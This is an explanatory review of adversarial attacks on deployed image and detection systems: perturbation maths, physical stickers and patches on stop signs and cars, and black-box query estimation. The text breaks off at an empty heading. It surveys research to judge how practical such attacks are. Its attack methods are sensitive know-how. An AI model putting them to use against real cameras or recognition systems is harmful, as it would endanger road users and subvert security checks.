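# Practical obstacles to adversarial attacks on deployed machine learning systems, and whether attackers' incentives will grow

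## Adversarial examples and the systems they target

An adversarial example is an input that an attacker has designed to make a machine learning model make a mistake. It can be a photograph with faint noise added, a pair of printed spectacle frames worn in front of a face recognition camera, or a spam email that misspells the words a filter looks for. Research on the subject grew rapidly from 2013, when Christian Szegedy and colleagues showed that changes too small for a person to notice could make a leading image classifier (a model that labels pictures) give the wrong answer. In *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a guide to terms from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) counted more than 11,354 papers on attacks against machine learning between 2021 and July 2024.

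Companies that run machine learning seem much less worried. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022) reviewed several surveys and concluded that practitioners persistently treat these attacks as a low priority. The few attackers on record had mostly succeeded by guesswork. This may be because the attacks are much harder to carry out against a working product than against a model on a researcher's own computer, because the people with a motive have easier ways to get what they want, or both. It matters how much each explanation contributes, because technical difficulty may shrink as methods improve, and motives may grow as companies hand more decisions to models.

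The broad definition of an adversarial example comes from *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017), an OpenAI post by Ian Goodfellow and five colleagues. Gilmer, Adams and colleagues adopted it in *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) because it emphasizes the attacker. Under this definition, an input counts because an attacker supplied it, regardless of what it looks like.

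Much of the research uses a narrower definition, in which the attacker makes a small change, called a perturbation, to an ordinary input that the model handles correctly. In the standard example, from Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), adding faint, calculated noise to a photograph of a panda caused the classifier to label it a gibbon. The NIST guide uses a similar definition, describing adversarial examples as similar to the original by some measure of distance.

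The narrow definition excludes some attacks that a targeted company would have to deal with. Image spam has no original, since the spammer composes the whole picture from scratch. Gilmer and colleagues also describe a crude attack in which the attacker submits an unaltered picture and hopes that the model gets it wrong.

### The standard formulation

The narrow definition does have one big advantage, which is that it turns into a clean mathematical problem. Take an input x with correct label y. Let L be the loss, the number that developers push down during training, which is large when the model's output is far from the correct label. The attacker looks for the perturbation δ that solves:

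maximise L(x + δ, y), subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is a norm, which measures the perturbation's size, and ε is the perturbation budget, the largest size the attacker may use. The choice of norm determines what counts as small. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel value, the ℓ2 norm is straight-line distance, and the ℓ0 norm is the number of values that change. In the panda picture, the budget was 0.007 in the ℓ∞ norm, about the smallest step an 8-bit image file can record.

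As written, the formula describes an untargeted attack, which succeeds with any wrong answer. A targeted attack needs one particular wrong answer, so the attacker lowers the loss for that label instead. For face recognition, *Visual Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in the Physical World* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes dodging, where the system fails to recognise the attacker, from impersonation, where it takes the attacker for a specific other person. Every targeted success is also an untargeted one, so a targeted attack can never be easier than an untargeted attack with the same input and budget.

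Finding an adversarial example is easy for anyone who has the model's parameters. Training a neural network already involves calculating how the loss changes with each parameter, and the same calculation gives the gradient with respect to the input, which shows which way to nudge each pixel to increase the loss. The nudges can be tiny because there are so many of them. For a simple linear model with n inputs and an average weight of size m, Goodfellow and colleagues showed that nudging every input by ε in the worst direction moves the output by ε × m × n. If m is 0.01 and ε is 0.007, the output moves by 0.007 for a model with 100 inputs and by 10.5 for a model with 150,000 inputs (roughly a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels), though each input changes by the same amount in both cases. Random noise of the same size mostly cancels out, so ordinary camera noise does not cause the same trouble.

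A single step of this kind produced error rates of 99.9% and 89.4% on two models that read handwritten digits, and 87.15% on a model that sorts small photographs. These models dated from 2014 and had no defenses. For the digits, the attack could change each pixel by up to a quarter of the range from black to white. Changes that large are plainly visible, though people could still read the digits.

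Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) strengthened the search in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* by taking many small steps instead of one and pulling the perturbation back inside the budget after each step. They ran this search from 100,000 random starting points on each of several test images, and it ended at nearly the same loss every time, so the attacker doesn't need a lucky start. They also trained models on the resulting attacks as a defence. Their defended photograph classifier was right on 87.3% of ordinary images and on 45.8% under their strongest attack with full access. That was a large improvement on an undefended model, but an attacker who had the parameters still had a better than even chance of success.

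### What the attacker may change

The budget ε is a stand-in for something harder to write down, namely what an attacker can get away with. Gilmer and colleagues tried to describe that directly. They sorted attackers into five groups by what limits them:

- Indistinguishable perturbation. The attacker receives an input and must alter it so that no person could tell. The panda is the textbook illustration.
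- Content-preserving perturbation. The attacker starts from a given input and may change it visibly, so long as the content survives. Someone who illegally restreams a pay-per-view boxing match can crop the video to escape a copyright filter, because the viewers only want to watch the fight.
- Non-suspicious input. Anything goes if an observer would take it for a real input. A group of people whom a venue has banned might disguise their faces to get past both its cameras and its guards.
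- Content-constrained input. The attacker can build any input that still delivers its payload: spam has to advertise something, and malware has to run.
- Unconstrained input. A thief trying to unlock a stolen phone can hold anything at all in front of its face recognition camera.

They looked for a real product whose attacker would need the first of these, true indistinguishability, but found no compelling case. Subtlety often helps, for instance by delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't achieve it can usually settle for something more visible. This is a problem for the standard formulation, which comes closest to the indistinguishable case but doesn't capture even that one well. For example, nobody will notice if a picture is shifted sideways by one pixel, yet for most pictures the change is large in all the usual norms.

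Gilmer and colleagues also ran a small experiment on what happens when an attacker ignores the perturbation budget. They used the digit classifier that Mądry and colleagues had trained to withstand ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.3, which kept 89.3% accuracy under the strongest attack in the original tests. When Gilmer and colleagues changed only the background pixels, by any amount, accuracy fell to zero even though the digits were still legible. A second attack drew a line across the image at a random angle, without using the model's parameters, and needed a median of six tries to find an error. Handwritten digits are a toy problem and no product depended on this classifier, but the result means that a defender can learn little from a robustness score within a budget about an attacker who has no reason to stay inside it.

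So real attackers have an easier task than the formula implies in this one respect, but nearly everything else about a deployed system makes their task harder.

### From the formula to a real target

In a white-box attack, the attacker has full knowledge of the model, including its parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker doesn't have the parameters. Cases in between, such as when the attacker knows the model's architecture but not its parameters, are called grey-box. Researchers use white-box attacks to test a model against the worst case. Vassilev and colleagues call black-box attacks the most practical because they need only the interfaces that ordinary users have.

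An attacker without the parameters cannot calculate the gradient directly, but there are two main ways around this. In a query attack, the attacker sends the target many inputs and learns from its answers. In a transfer attack, the attacker prepares adversarial examples on another model, the surrogate model, and hopes that they also work on the target. They often do, so OpenAI concluded that hiding a model's gradient does not protect it, because the same inputs still produce errors and the attacker has only lost some information about where to find them. Losing that information can still weaken an attack. When Mądry and colleagues ran the same attack on their defended photograph classifier, it cut accuracy to 50.0% with full access, but only to 64.2% when they prepared it on a separately trained copy. That copy had the same design as the target, which made it about as good a surrogate as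 an attacker could hope for.

Attacks also differ in where the perturbation is added. A digital attack changes the data after the sensor has recorded it, while a physical attack alters objects or light so that the sensor records the adversarial example. If the attacker can upload a file, a digital attack is enough. To change the digital image inside somebody else's car or security camera, the attacker would first have to break into the device, and might then have little need to fool the model.

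Wang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Examples in the Physical World*, write the physical version as:

x_adv = x + R(M(δ), c)

M stands for manufacture, such as printing the pattern on paper or cloth. R stands for re-sampling, when a camera or microphone turns the object back into data, and c stands for the circumstances at that moment, including light, distance and angle. The attacker chooses δ, but the model receives only what remains of it after M and R. A perturbation with a tiny budget rarely survives both, because a printer loses fine detail and a camera then loses more. Most physical attacks therefore use bold patches that anyone can see, so the attacker again has to worry about arousing suspicion.

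The model is only one part of what the attacker faces. Apruzzese and colleagues describe a machine learning system as a chain: an input arrives, preprocessing cleans or converts it, the model produces an output, and further processing turns that output into a decision. Some inputs never reach the model. A network intrusion detector, for example, may send traffic that matches a known attack signature down a separate path that uses no machine learning. Some systems' effects are so indirect or delayed that outsiders can't tell whether the model has reacted to their inputs at all, which makes query attacks harder. *Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (2023) lists attacking stand-alone models among the main limitations of the research, because a manipulated input has to pass every layer and filter of the real system.

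An attack succeeds at the model level when the model gives the wrong output on an input or a video frame, and at the system level when the whole deployed system does what the attacker wanted. Even if a car's sign classifier misreads a stop sign, the car may still stop at the junction. Gilmer and colleagues point out that designers of self-driving cars must plan for such errors anyway, because real signs sometimes blow over or go missing.

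Physical attacks have mostly targeted cameras and other sensors used in face recognition, driving and surveillance. Digital attacks target spam filters, malware detectors and the moderation systems of social networks, and voice assistants can be attacked either way. All of these are predictive systems, which label or score their inputs. As of March 2025, Vassilev and colleagues judged that such systems still made up the majority of industrial applications. Large language models have added a related problem, prompt injection, in which an attacker places text where the model will read it so that the model follows the attacker's instructions instead of the user's. The NIST guide classifies prompt injection separately. It does not require gradients, and ordinary sentences can be enough to carry it out.

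### What a real attack has to get right

Put together, a worthwhile attack on a deployed system has to meet four conditions at once:

1. It works under the conditions it actually meets, such as the distance, angle and light at which a camera records it.
2. It works on a model that the attacker cannot see.
3. Its effect gets through the rest of the system.
4. The gain repays the cost, and no easier method would do the same job.

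The last condition, which is unrelated to machine learning, is that the attacker has no easier method. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (2020) notes that attackers have options besides adversarial examples, and someone who wants cars to miss a stop sign can knock it over.

An attack that depends on several steps can usually fail even when each step usually succeeds. Suppose a printed pattern works only if four independent steps succeed: the pattern survives manufacture, the camera records it well enough, a model the attacker has not seen makes an error, and the rest of the system acts on that error. If each step succeeds 70% of the time, the whole attack succeeds about 24% of the time (0.7⁴), although a laboratory test of the third step alone would show a 70% success rate. If better methods raised the rate for each step to 90%, the overall rate would rise to about 66%.

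Real steps are rarely independent. A bigger, bolder pattern may be more likely to survive the printer, the camera and the switch to an unfamiliar model, which would push the joint success rate above 24%, though never above the 70% of a single step. A guard is also more likely to notice such a pattern. How much a low success rate matters depends on how often the attacker can try. At 24% per attempt, ten independent attempts give a 94% chance of at least one success, which is enough for a spammer who sends thousands of messages. Someone who approaches a guarded gate in a disguise probably gets one attempt, and failure may lead to arrest.

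## Working across viewpoints, distances and light

Someone who sticks a printed pattern on a road sign can't control exactly what the model receives, because each passing camera photographs the pattern from a different position and in different light. Researchers began working on this obstacle in 2016 and have made real progress, though mostly within ranges of distance and angle they chose themselves.

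### Why a new view spoils a perturbation

In the linear model from the previous section, the output moved by 10.5 because all 150,000 nudges pushed it the same way. If the camera moves and the nudges land on different weights, pushing the output up or down at random, most of them cancel. The output then typically changes by ε × m × √n, or about 0.03, so the perturbation loses more than 99% of its effect even though its size is unchanged.

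Real attacks degrade less sharply than this, and coarse patterns degrade less than fine ones. Shifting the picture sideways by one pixel inverts a pattern that alternates between light and dark at every pixel, but changes at most a tenth of the pixels in a pattern of squares ten pixels wide. Blur similarly wipes out the fine pattern but only softens the edges of the coarse one.

Distance severely blurs an adversarial pattern. A sign that is 160 pixels wide in a photograph from 5 feet away is only 20 pixels wide from 40 feet, so each pixel in the distant picture averages a block of 64 pixels in the near one. Viewing a flat sign from 60° to the side compresses the pattern to half its width. Dim light reduces the contrast between the pattern and its surroundings, and the camera's sensor adds random noise.

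Some obstacles don't depend on where the camera is. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, point out that digital attacks usually spread the perturbation over the whole picture, while somebody attacking a road sign can change the sign but not the trees behind it. Printers also can't reproduce every colour. To deal with this, Eykholt and colleagues added a penalty called the non-printability score, which comes from earlier work on printed spectacle frames:

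NPS = Σ (over colours p in the pattern) Π (over printable colours q) |p − q|

For each colour in the pattern, the formula multiplies together that colour's distances from all the colours the printer can produce. If the printer can produce the colour, one of those distances is zero, so the product is zero and there is no penalty.

A print is never a perfect copy. *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) compared digital patterns with their prints and found that 99.34% of pixels differed on average. A slight colour cast over the whole print would be enough to produce such a figure, so the difference may be less serious than it sounds. Pictures of the same scene taken 30 seconds apart under controlled conditions also differed. Wang and colleagues add that a sharper printer, smoother paper and a better camera all preserve more of the pattern.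 The attacker can choose the printer and paper but not the camera, which belongs to the target.

### Printing and photographing ordinary attacks

*Adversarial Examples in the Physical World* (Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio, 2016) reported the first systematic test of whether digital attacks still work when printed and photographed. The researchers attacked Inception v3, a classifier for everyday photographs, with access to its parameters. They printed adversarial examples on an office printer and photographed the pages with a phone, in normal indoor light and from roughly straight ahead. Software used codes in the corners of each page to find the images, straighten them and resize them to their original dimensions. This removed most of the effect of distance and angle, so the experiment mainly tested printing, lighting, blur and noise.

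Their measure was the destruction rate, which is the share of successful adversarial examples that stop working after some transformation T. Here T means printing and photographing:

d = N(clean right, adversarial wrong, T(adversarial) right) / N(clean right, adversarial wrong)

N is the number of images that meet the conditions in the brackets. A rate of 0% means every attack survived, and 100% means none did. The calculation excludes images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack.

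The table gives the rates for randomly chosen images. The budget ε is in brightness levels, on a scale from 0 to 255.

| Budget ε | One large step | Many small steps | Many small steps towards the least likely label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 12.5% | 40.4% | 72.2% |
| 8 | 33.3% | 52.1% | 86.3% |
| 4 | 46.7% | 52.4% | 90.3% |
| 2 | 61.1% | 71.7% | 82.1% |

Larger perturbations mostly survived printing and photographing better, but the attack that was strongest on digital images was the weakest after this process. With ε at 16, the classifier got only 1.0% of the digital images right when the attack aimed at the least likely label, compared with 36.3% when it took a single large step. After printing and photographing, those figures were 60.0% and 36.4%. The classifier got 71.1% of the unaltered images right when they went through the same process as the least-likely-label images.

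Kurakin and colleagues attribute this to how the perturbations are made. A single step changes pixels by the full amount allowed and produces coarse, strong noise. Many small steps produce subtler patterns that rely on exact pixel values, which the camera doesn't preserve. A further test, limited to images on which the digital attack had succeeded and the classifier was at least 80% confident in its wrong answer, supports this explanation. Selecting these images lowered the single-step attack's destruction rate at ε = 16 from 12.5% to 5.1%. It raised the rate for many small steps from 40.4% to 60.0%, probably because the extra confidence came from the details that printing destroys.

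They also applied simulated changes one at a time to adversarial versions of 1,000 images. Changing brightness or contrast destroyed fewer than 5% of the attacks from the two methods that didn't aim at a particular label, and fewer than 20% of those that aimed at the least likely label. Blur, noise and JPEG compression destroyed far more, and could stop 80% to 90% of the attacks built from small steps.

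None of these attacks accounted for the camera, so an attacker could achieve at least these rates under the same conditions. The rates provide little evidence of how well the attacks would work against a camera in a moving car, where the scene has no codes in its corners for straightening the image.

### The dispute of 2017

Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (July 2017) that a car's movement makes an attack on a road sign hard to sustain. The camera has a fixed resolution, so the pattern on the sign covers more pixels as the car approaches. They expected an attack to work only over a small range of distances, so a car that takes a majority vote over successive video frames would eventually read the sign correctly.

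They tested YOLO, a widely used detector. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while a detector finds the objects in a scene, draws a box around each and labels them. They computed perturbations of stop signs, with a large budget of 51 brightness levels, printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. Because the prints were small, the photographs imitated views of a real sign from a few metres away. When the perturbations were computed in many small steps, YOLO found 29% of the attacked signs and 65% of the unaltered ones at 0.5 metres, so the attack clearly worked. At 1.5 metres, it found 27% of the attacked signs and 28% of the unaltered ones. The destruction rate rose from 32% to 86%.

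Some attacks, though, work better from further away. A single-step attack on a separate traffic sign classifier produced coarser patterns, and its destruction rate fell from 70% at half a metre to 22% at 1.5 metres. Each pattern seems to work best at a certain distance, and coarse patterns seem to work best from further away.

Lu and colleagues attached posters to a real stop sign and drove towards it several times with a camera on the windscreen. The detector rarely misread the altered signs. It once mistook a sign for a sports ball in two frames, but identified it correctly in all the others.

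This was good evidence against the attacks of the day but weaker evidence about attacks in general. At 1.5 metres YOLO missed 72% of the unaltered signs too, so the attack made little difference partly because the detector was already failing on most signs. A majority vote over frames like those would miss an unaltered sign as well. The researchers also admitted that their method wasted effort on parts of the detector's output that had nothing to do with stop signs. Most importantly, they had computed each perturbation for a single view. They asked whether anyone could build one that worked under most viewing conditions, and thought that if not, adversarial examples might become "a curiosity with little practical impact".

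#### Optimising over many views at once

The reply came from Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2018), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, whose work first circulated in 2017. Their idea, expectation over transformation, is to include the changes of view in the optimisation. The attacker chooses a range T of transformations t, such as rotations, changes of scale and changes of light, and then looks for the altered input x′ that solves:

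maximise E[ log P(y_target | t(x′)) − λ · d(t(x′), t(x)) ], averaged over t drawn from T

P(y_target | t(x′)) is the probability that the classifier gives the attacker's chosen label after the transformation. The distance d measures how different the altered and original inputs look after the same transformation, and λ sets how heavily that difference counts against the attack. At each step the program draws a random batch of transformations, calculates the gradient through each one and adjusts the input in the average direction. Averaging cancels changes that help in one view but hurt in the others, and keeps changes that help in most views.

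The same method works for solid objects. In a computer rendering of an object, every pixel is a weighted sum of points on the object's coloured surface plus a constant, so an attacker can compute gradients through the rendering. Athalye and colleagues used 40 poses at a time, and for objects they meant to print, they also simulated camera noise, changes in lighting and errors in the printer's colours.

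"Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples" describes a 3D-printed turtle whose surface was optimised to look like a rifle to a classifier. In 100 photographs taken from around the turtle, the classifier labelled it a rifle in 82%, something else wrong in 16% and a turtle in 2%. The attack was less reliable on a baseball meant to be classified as espresso, which received that label in 59% of photographs, another wrong label in 31% and the correct one in 10%. The classifier labelled unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time. In simulation, 200 combinations of object and target label succeeded in 83.4% of views on average, with a standard deviation of 21.7 points, so some combinations were much harder than others.

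The turtle showed that an attack can keep working as the object rotates, since the optimisation covered every possible orientation. It was much weaker evidence about distance, which was Lu and colleagues' main complaint. During the optimisation the camera's distance varied only between 2.5 and 3.0 units, so the furthest view was 20% further away than the nearest, whereas Lu and colleagues had tripled the distance.

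#### Stickers on road signs

Eykholt and colleagues tried to make a classifier read a stop sign as a speed limit sign, testing full-size signs over a wider range of distances. They also averaged over many views, but they combined simulated changes with real photographs of signs from different distances and angles, because a simulation may leave out physical effects. A mask kept the perturbation on the sign and, for the sticker attacks, confined it to areas shaped like graffiti or abstract art.

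In the stationary tests, the camera photographed the sign from fifteen positions, between 5 and 40 feet away and up to 60° to the side. In the drive-by tests, a car approached the sign from about 250 feet away on a straight road, at up to 20 miles per hour, and the researchers classified every tenth frame of the video. The rates count only images that the classifier labeled with the speed limit the attacker wanted.

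| Perturbation | Classifier's training signs | Stationary | Drive-by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poster over the whole sign | American | 100% | 100% |
| Graffiti-like stickers | American | 66.67% | not reported |
| Abstract stickers | American | 100% | 84.8% |
| Abstract stickers | German, with American stop signs | 80% | 87.5% |

These results, obtained over an eightfold range of distances, are much better than those of Lu and colleagues. The graffiti-like stickers missed their target at five positions, all within 10 feet of the sign, and worked every time from 15 feet outwards. This fits the idea that coarse patterns work best from further away.

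But the researchers made the attack easier by cropping each picture to the sign by hand before classifying it. When they used less exact crops, the abstract stickers produced the intended speed limit in an average of 70% of cases on the American classifier and 60% on the German one. The classifiers still mislabelled the sign in 90% and 100% of cases respectively, which could be dangerous even when the label wasn't the intended one.

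#### Classifiers and detectors

The next objection concerned cropping. In *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (October 2017), Lu, Sibai and colleagues ran two standard detectors, YOLO and Faster R-CNN, on the pictures and videos from the sticker experiments. Both found the altered signs about as well as real ones.

Lu and colleagues argued that cropping a picture closely to the sign and resizing it to a standard size cancels most of the effect of distance and angle, which would mean that the apparent robustness to distance came largely from the cropping. A detector has to draw its own box around the sign and can't place it very exactly, so the pattern's position within the box varies slightly. The attacked classifiers also used only 32 by 32 pixels, while each prediction in YOLO uses at least 64 by 64, along with some of the scene outside the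 box. Lu and colleagues regarded an attack on a system that can only label perfectly cropped road signs as no particular threat in itself, because such a system has no practical use.

Lu and colleagues were right that fooling a detector is a different task from fooling a classifier. But they tested YOLO and Faster R-CNN with stickers made for two small classifiers, and an attack often fails on a model it wasn't made for, even if that model is another classifier. The experiment therefore couldn't show whether the stickers failed because the targets were detectors or because the stickers were made for other models. Lu and colleagues said only that there was no evidence yet of a physical pattern that fooled a detector, and allowed that one might exist.

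By December 2017, Eykholt and colleagues had extended their method to YOLO. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, list several attacks that followed, including ShapeShifter, a 2018 attack on Faster R-CNN that remained effective under changes of view. Both sides were therefore partly right, since perturbations computed for one view do mostly fail from a moving car, but an attacker who optimises for many views, against the right kind of model, can do much better.

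### The price of a wider range

Attacks that work under more conditions usually need more visible perturbations. Athalye and colleagues found that the wider the range of transformations, the larger the perturbation had to be. A perturbation that only had to survive rotations of up to 30° could be smaller than one that had to survive rotation, movement and changes of scale together. In their experiments, the average distance per pixel between the original and altered versions was 5.6 × 10⁻⁵ for flat images and 5.9 × 10⁻³ for solid objects, about a hundred times more. The two experiments used different pictures and settings, so the ratio is only a rough guide to how much larger perturbations must be in three dimensions.

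Lu and colleagues described the same effect in two pictures of a cat that OpenAI produced in 2017. One fooled a classifier at several scales, and its only flaw was slight blurring of the fur. The other worked at several scales and orientations but had obviously been tampered with.

An attack on a single view can use every weakness the model has in that view, but an attack on a thousand views can use only the weaknesses they share, so it must exploit each one more strongly. It also has to rely on coarse shapes, because only these remain visible at a distance, and people notice them. When the views vary too much, no solution exists. Athalye and colleagues say their method can fail if the allowed perturbation is too small or the range of transformations is too wide.

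An attacker can partly avoid this trade-off by making the pattern visible but uninteresting, as with the stickers that resemble graffiti. In *Adversarial Wear and Tear*, Irshad, Lee and colleagues (2025) imitated cracks, rust, fading and dirt. They trained an image generator on photographs of clean and damaged signs, then searched the kinds of damage it could produce for ones that made a classifier fail. The trade-off remained, as more severe simulated damage raised the success rate but made the picture look less like the clean sign. Even so, 32 participants found the altered signs fairly realistic, giving them an average of 3.66 on a scale from 1 to 5, compared with 4.17 for real signs, 2.17 for attacks with simulated laser beams and 1.66 for those with simulated shadows.

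There is less physical evidence than digital evidence for this method. Irshad and colleagues printed a picture of a 50 speed limit sign with simulated damage and photographed it indoors and outdoors from several distances and angles. They show examples of photographs that the classifier misread. The same cracks and rust would be harder to produce on a metal sign.

Software can also look for visible patterns, which is another risk for the attacker. In tests with printed patches, *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (2025) found that two existing defences, LGS and NAPGuard, effectively removed the patches before they could affect the detector.

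### Physical tests since 2025

Newer methods almost always average over many views, so the useful question is now over what range of conditions a given pattern works. According to *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters* (2025), existing studies often present isolated successes, which hide how limited the patches are. Its own tests used life-size cardboard figures under controlled laboratory lighting, with the patches shown on a digital screen. This setup is easy to repeat and makes comparisons fair, but it leaves out printing errors and creased clothing.

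#### Distance and angle

Distance still weakens attacks considerably. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* tested 30 patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres, under five levels of light and from angles across a half-circle. The detector's average precision, a combined score for finding objects and avoiding false alarms, rose from 60% at 3 metres to 85% at 9 metres. The patches may still have lowered the score somewhat at 9 metres, but most of their effect had gone at that distance, which a car covers in under a second at city speeds.

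Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, mapped the problem in more detail. They define a patch's operational envelope as the set of viewing conditions under which the attack succeeds:

E = { θ in Θ : S(θ) = 1 }

Here θ is the camera's position, direction and zoom, Θ is the full range of conditions in the test, and S is 1 if the attack works and 0 otherwise. A single successful photograph shows only that the attack works at one value of θ.

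Researchers reconstructed real places as 3D computer models, attached a fixed patch to an object in each, and rendered each scene from more than 2,400 views. Across 87 scenes, including 28 from the driving dataset of the robotaxi company Waymo, patches that succeeded at the view they were made for often became far less successful outside a narrow range of views. Optimising the patch over realistic changes in geometry widened that range. Penalising unprintable colours and rough textures mainly affected how the patch looked and printed.

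Their work also casts doubt on the common shortcut of pasting a patch into a flat picture, then stretching and rotating it. This method keeps the pattern looking as though it faced the camera, so at close range and from steep angles it can predict high success where the real patch almost never works. Yuan and Zhang compared both methods with matching photographs from seven real scenes. Overall success rates from their reconstructions agreed with the photographs at 99.30%, against 93.54% for the flat method. The flat method's errors were concentrated at these difficult angles, so the overall figure understates how inaccurate it is there. Their results cover flat patches in mostly static scenes, and the great majority of their pictures are renderings.

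An attack doesn't always need to work across a wide range of conditions. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025), which attacked traffic light detectors, optimised its patches only for tilts of up to 5° and rotations within the image of up to 10°, with brightness between 0.4 and 1.6 times normal. This may be reasonable for a traffic light, since drivers mostly see it from the front, but the same patch would probably be unreliable at a junction where cars approach from the side.

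#### Where the pattern goes

Woo and Lee tested patches meant to hide cars from a detector looking down from the air. They placed one patch on a car's roof, or several on the ground around it. In digital tests the patches around the car were the most effective, reducing the detector's confidence that an object was there by 85.51% on average. In physical tests the roof patch did better, with a confidence ratio between 0.197 and 0.343, where lower is better for the attacker. Woo and Lee attribute this to the roof patch being more consistently visible. An attacker who relied on the digital tests would therefore have chosen the less effective placement. Kurakin and colleagues' digital results would similarly have led an attacker to the wrong method of computing a perturbation.

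The patches were also large. The roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres, and each strip on the ground was 3.2 metres long. A patch covering much of a car's roof might hide the car from the detector, but a person looking at the same picture would probably still see it.

#### Light and weather

Moderate changes in brightness are the easiest condition for attackers to handle. They did little to weaken attacks even in 2016, and they are easy to simulate. Weather has proved harder to handle. Woo and Lee added simulated weather to their optimisation to try to make the patches more robust, but found that it didn't necessarily help and could even make an effective pattern harder to find.

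Light is a much bigger problem when the attack itself consists of light. In *Projecting Trouble*, Nichols and Jasper (2018) projected light onto ten small toy objects to disrupt a classifier, and succeeded with six, with the camera, projector and object all in fixed positions. An attacker can switch off a projected pattern and leave nothing behind. However, plain white light often did as well as an optimised pattern. White light cut the average score for a toy aeroplane from 1.000 to 0.151, compared with 0.133 for the optimised pattern. A projector can only add light, so it can't turn a pale surface dark, and sunlight would presumably overpower most projectors. In 2025, Irshad and colleagues still described attacks with light as typically needing controlled illumination or dim surroundings.

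#### How much of this is a barrier

Some recent results are more favourable to attackers. *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Object Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2026) reports consistently high success rates for printed patches in real scenes, despite complex changes in the environment. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the narrow range of conditions that Yuan and Zhang found, because a patch can succeed in most of the pictures a research team takes and still fail in most of those a passing car would take, depending on where the team stood.

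*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* concludes that attackers need to optimise the pattern in the physical world instead of in simulation, adjusting it according to what a real camera records. This accounts for printing errors and sensor noise without having to model them. But it requires time, equipment and repeated access to a scene like the target's, which is easier to arrange in a laboratory than at a road junction.

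A pattern that works well from the front fails most often when the angle is steep or the distance changes a lot. How much this protects a system depends on who controls the view. A car's camera sees a road sign from many distances, and the attacker can't choose which of them count. At a face recognition gate, the camera is fixed and the attacker walks up to it, so the attacker can choose the distance and largely the angle. Eykholt and colleagues noted that the printed spectacle frames worked in similar conditions, where pose, distance and lighting varied little. Changing viewpoints probably protect the gate much less than they protect a car.

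The attacker's job was also easier in many of these experiments because the target model's parameters were known. Kurakin, Athalye, Eykholt and their colleagues all used those parameters to compute their main attacks, and so did Woo and Lee, who describe their set-up as measuring the upper bound of the detector's vulnerability.

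## Attacking a model without access to its parameters

Most outsiders can't read a deployed model's parameters, so they can't calculate which change to an input would do the most damage. They can still estimate it, either from the target's outputs in a query attack or from a surrogate model in a transfer attack. Both estimates contain errors, so the attacker usually needs a larger perturbation. This is a much more serious obstacle for attackers who need the change to stay invisible than for those who don't.

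### What a wrong direction costs

The simplest case is a linear classifier that chooses between two labels. It multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the results and a constant b, and picks the label according to whether the total is above or below zero:

score = w · x + b

Here w is the list of weights and x is the input. Let m be the margin, meaning the distance between the score and zero (in the first section, m stood for the average weight instead). To flip the label, the attacker has to push the score by m. A perturbation of length ‖δ‖ pushes it by ‖w‖ × ‖δ‖ × cos θ, where θ is the angle between the perturbation and the direction that moves the score fastest towards zero. The attacker therefore needs a length of:

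‖δ‖ = m / (‖w‖ cos θ)

An attacker who knows w can perturb the input in exactly the right direction. The cosine is then 1, and the perturbation has length m/‖w‖, the shortest that works. With a cosine of 0.25, the perturbation has to be four times as long, and if it is at a right angle to w, no length is enough.

The same thing happens with the ℓ∞ norm, which most tests on images use. Suppose all the weights have the same size and the attacker only has to guess whether to nudge each pixel up or down. If 62.5% of the guesses are right and 37.5% are wrong, the attack has only 25% of the effect it would have if every guess were right. The attacker then needs a budget ε four times as large to get the same effect.

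On this view, secrecy multiplies the model's existing robustness. If training doubles the size of the smallest change that fools the model, it also doubles the perturbation a black-box attacker needs. But a very fragile model stays fairly fragile even when its parameters are secret. Ten times the perturbation budget from the panda example in the first section would be about 18 brightness levels out of 255, which a person might well overlook in a busy photograph.

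### Estimating the direction from queries

If the target reports its score, the attacker can nudge the input in a random direction and see how much the score changes. The change measures how far w points in that direction. The attacker can then estimate w by adding up many such directions, each weighted by the change it produced.

In a space with d dimensions, one random direction captures 1/d of the squared length of w on average. Random directions in a large space are almost perpendicular to each other, so k of them capture about k/d, and the cosine between the estimate and w is about:

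cos θ ≈ √(k/d)

A colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels has d = 150,528 values. Testing 1,500 directions gives a cosine of about 0.1, so the perturbation has to be ten times as long as the shortest one. Halving the perturbation's length takes four times as many directions. A cosine of 0.25 takes about 9,400 directions, and 0.5 takes about 37,600. An attacker who picks one direction at random, without querying the model, would typically need a perturbation about 388 times as long as the shortest one.

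*Robustness of classifiers* (2016) proves a corresponding theorem for linear classifiers. If the attacker can use only k randomly chosen dimensions out of d, the smallest perturbation that works is about √(d/k) times as large as it would be with all d. Using 1% of the dimensions therefore again requires a perturbation about ten times as large. According to the paper, people might still not notice it in complex visual tasks.

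These numbers assume that the target returns exact scores. If it returns only a label, a small change to the input usually leaves the label the same, so the attacker first has to find an input close to the boundary between two labels. Even then, each query shows only which side of the boundary the input is on. The attacker can still estimate the direction, but needs more queries to do so.

### Borrowing the direction from another model

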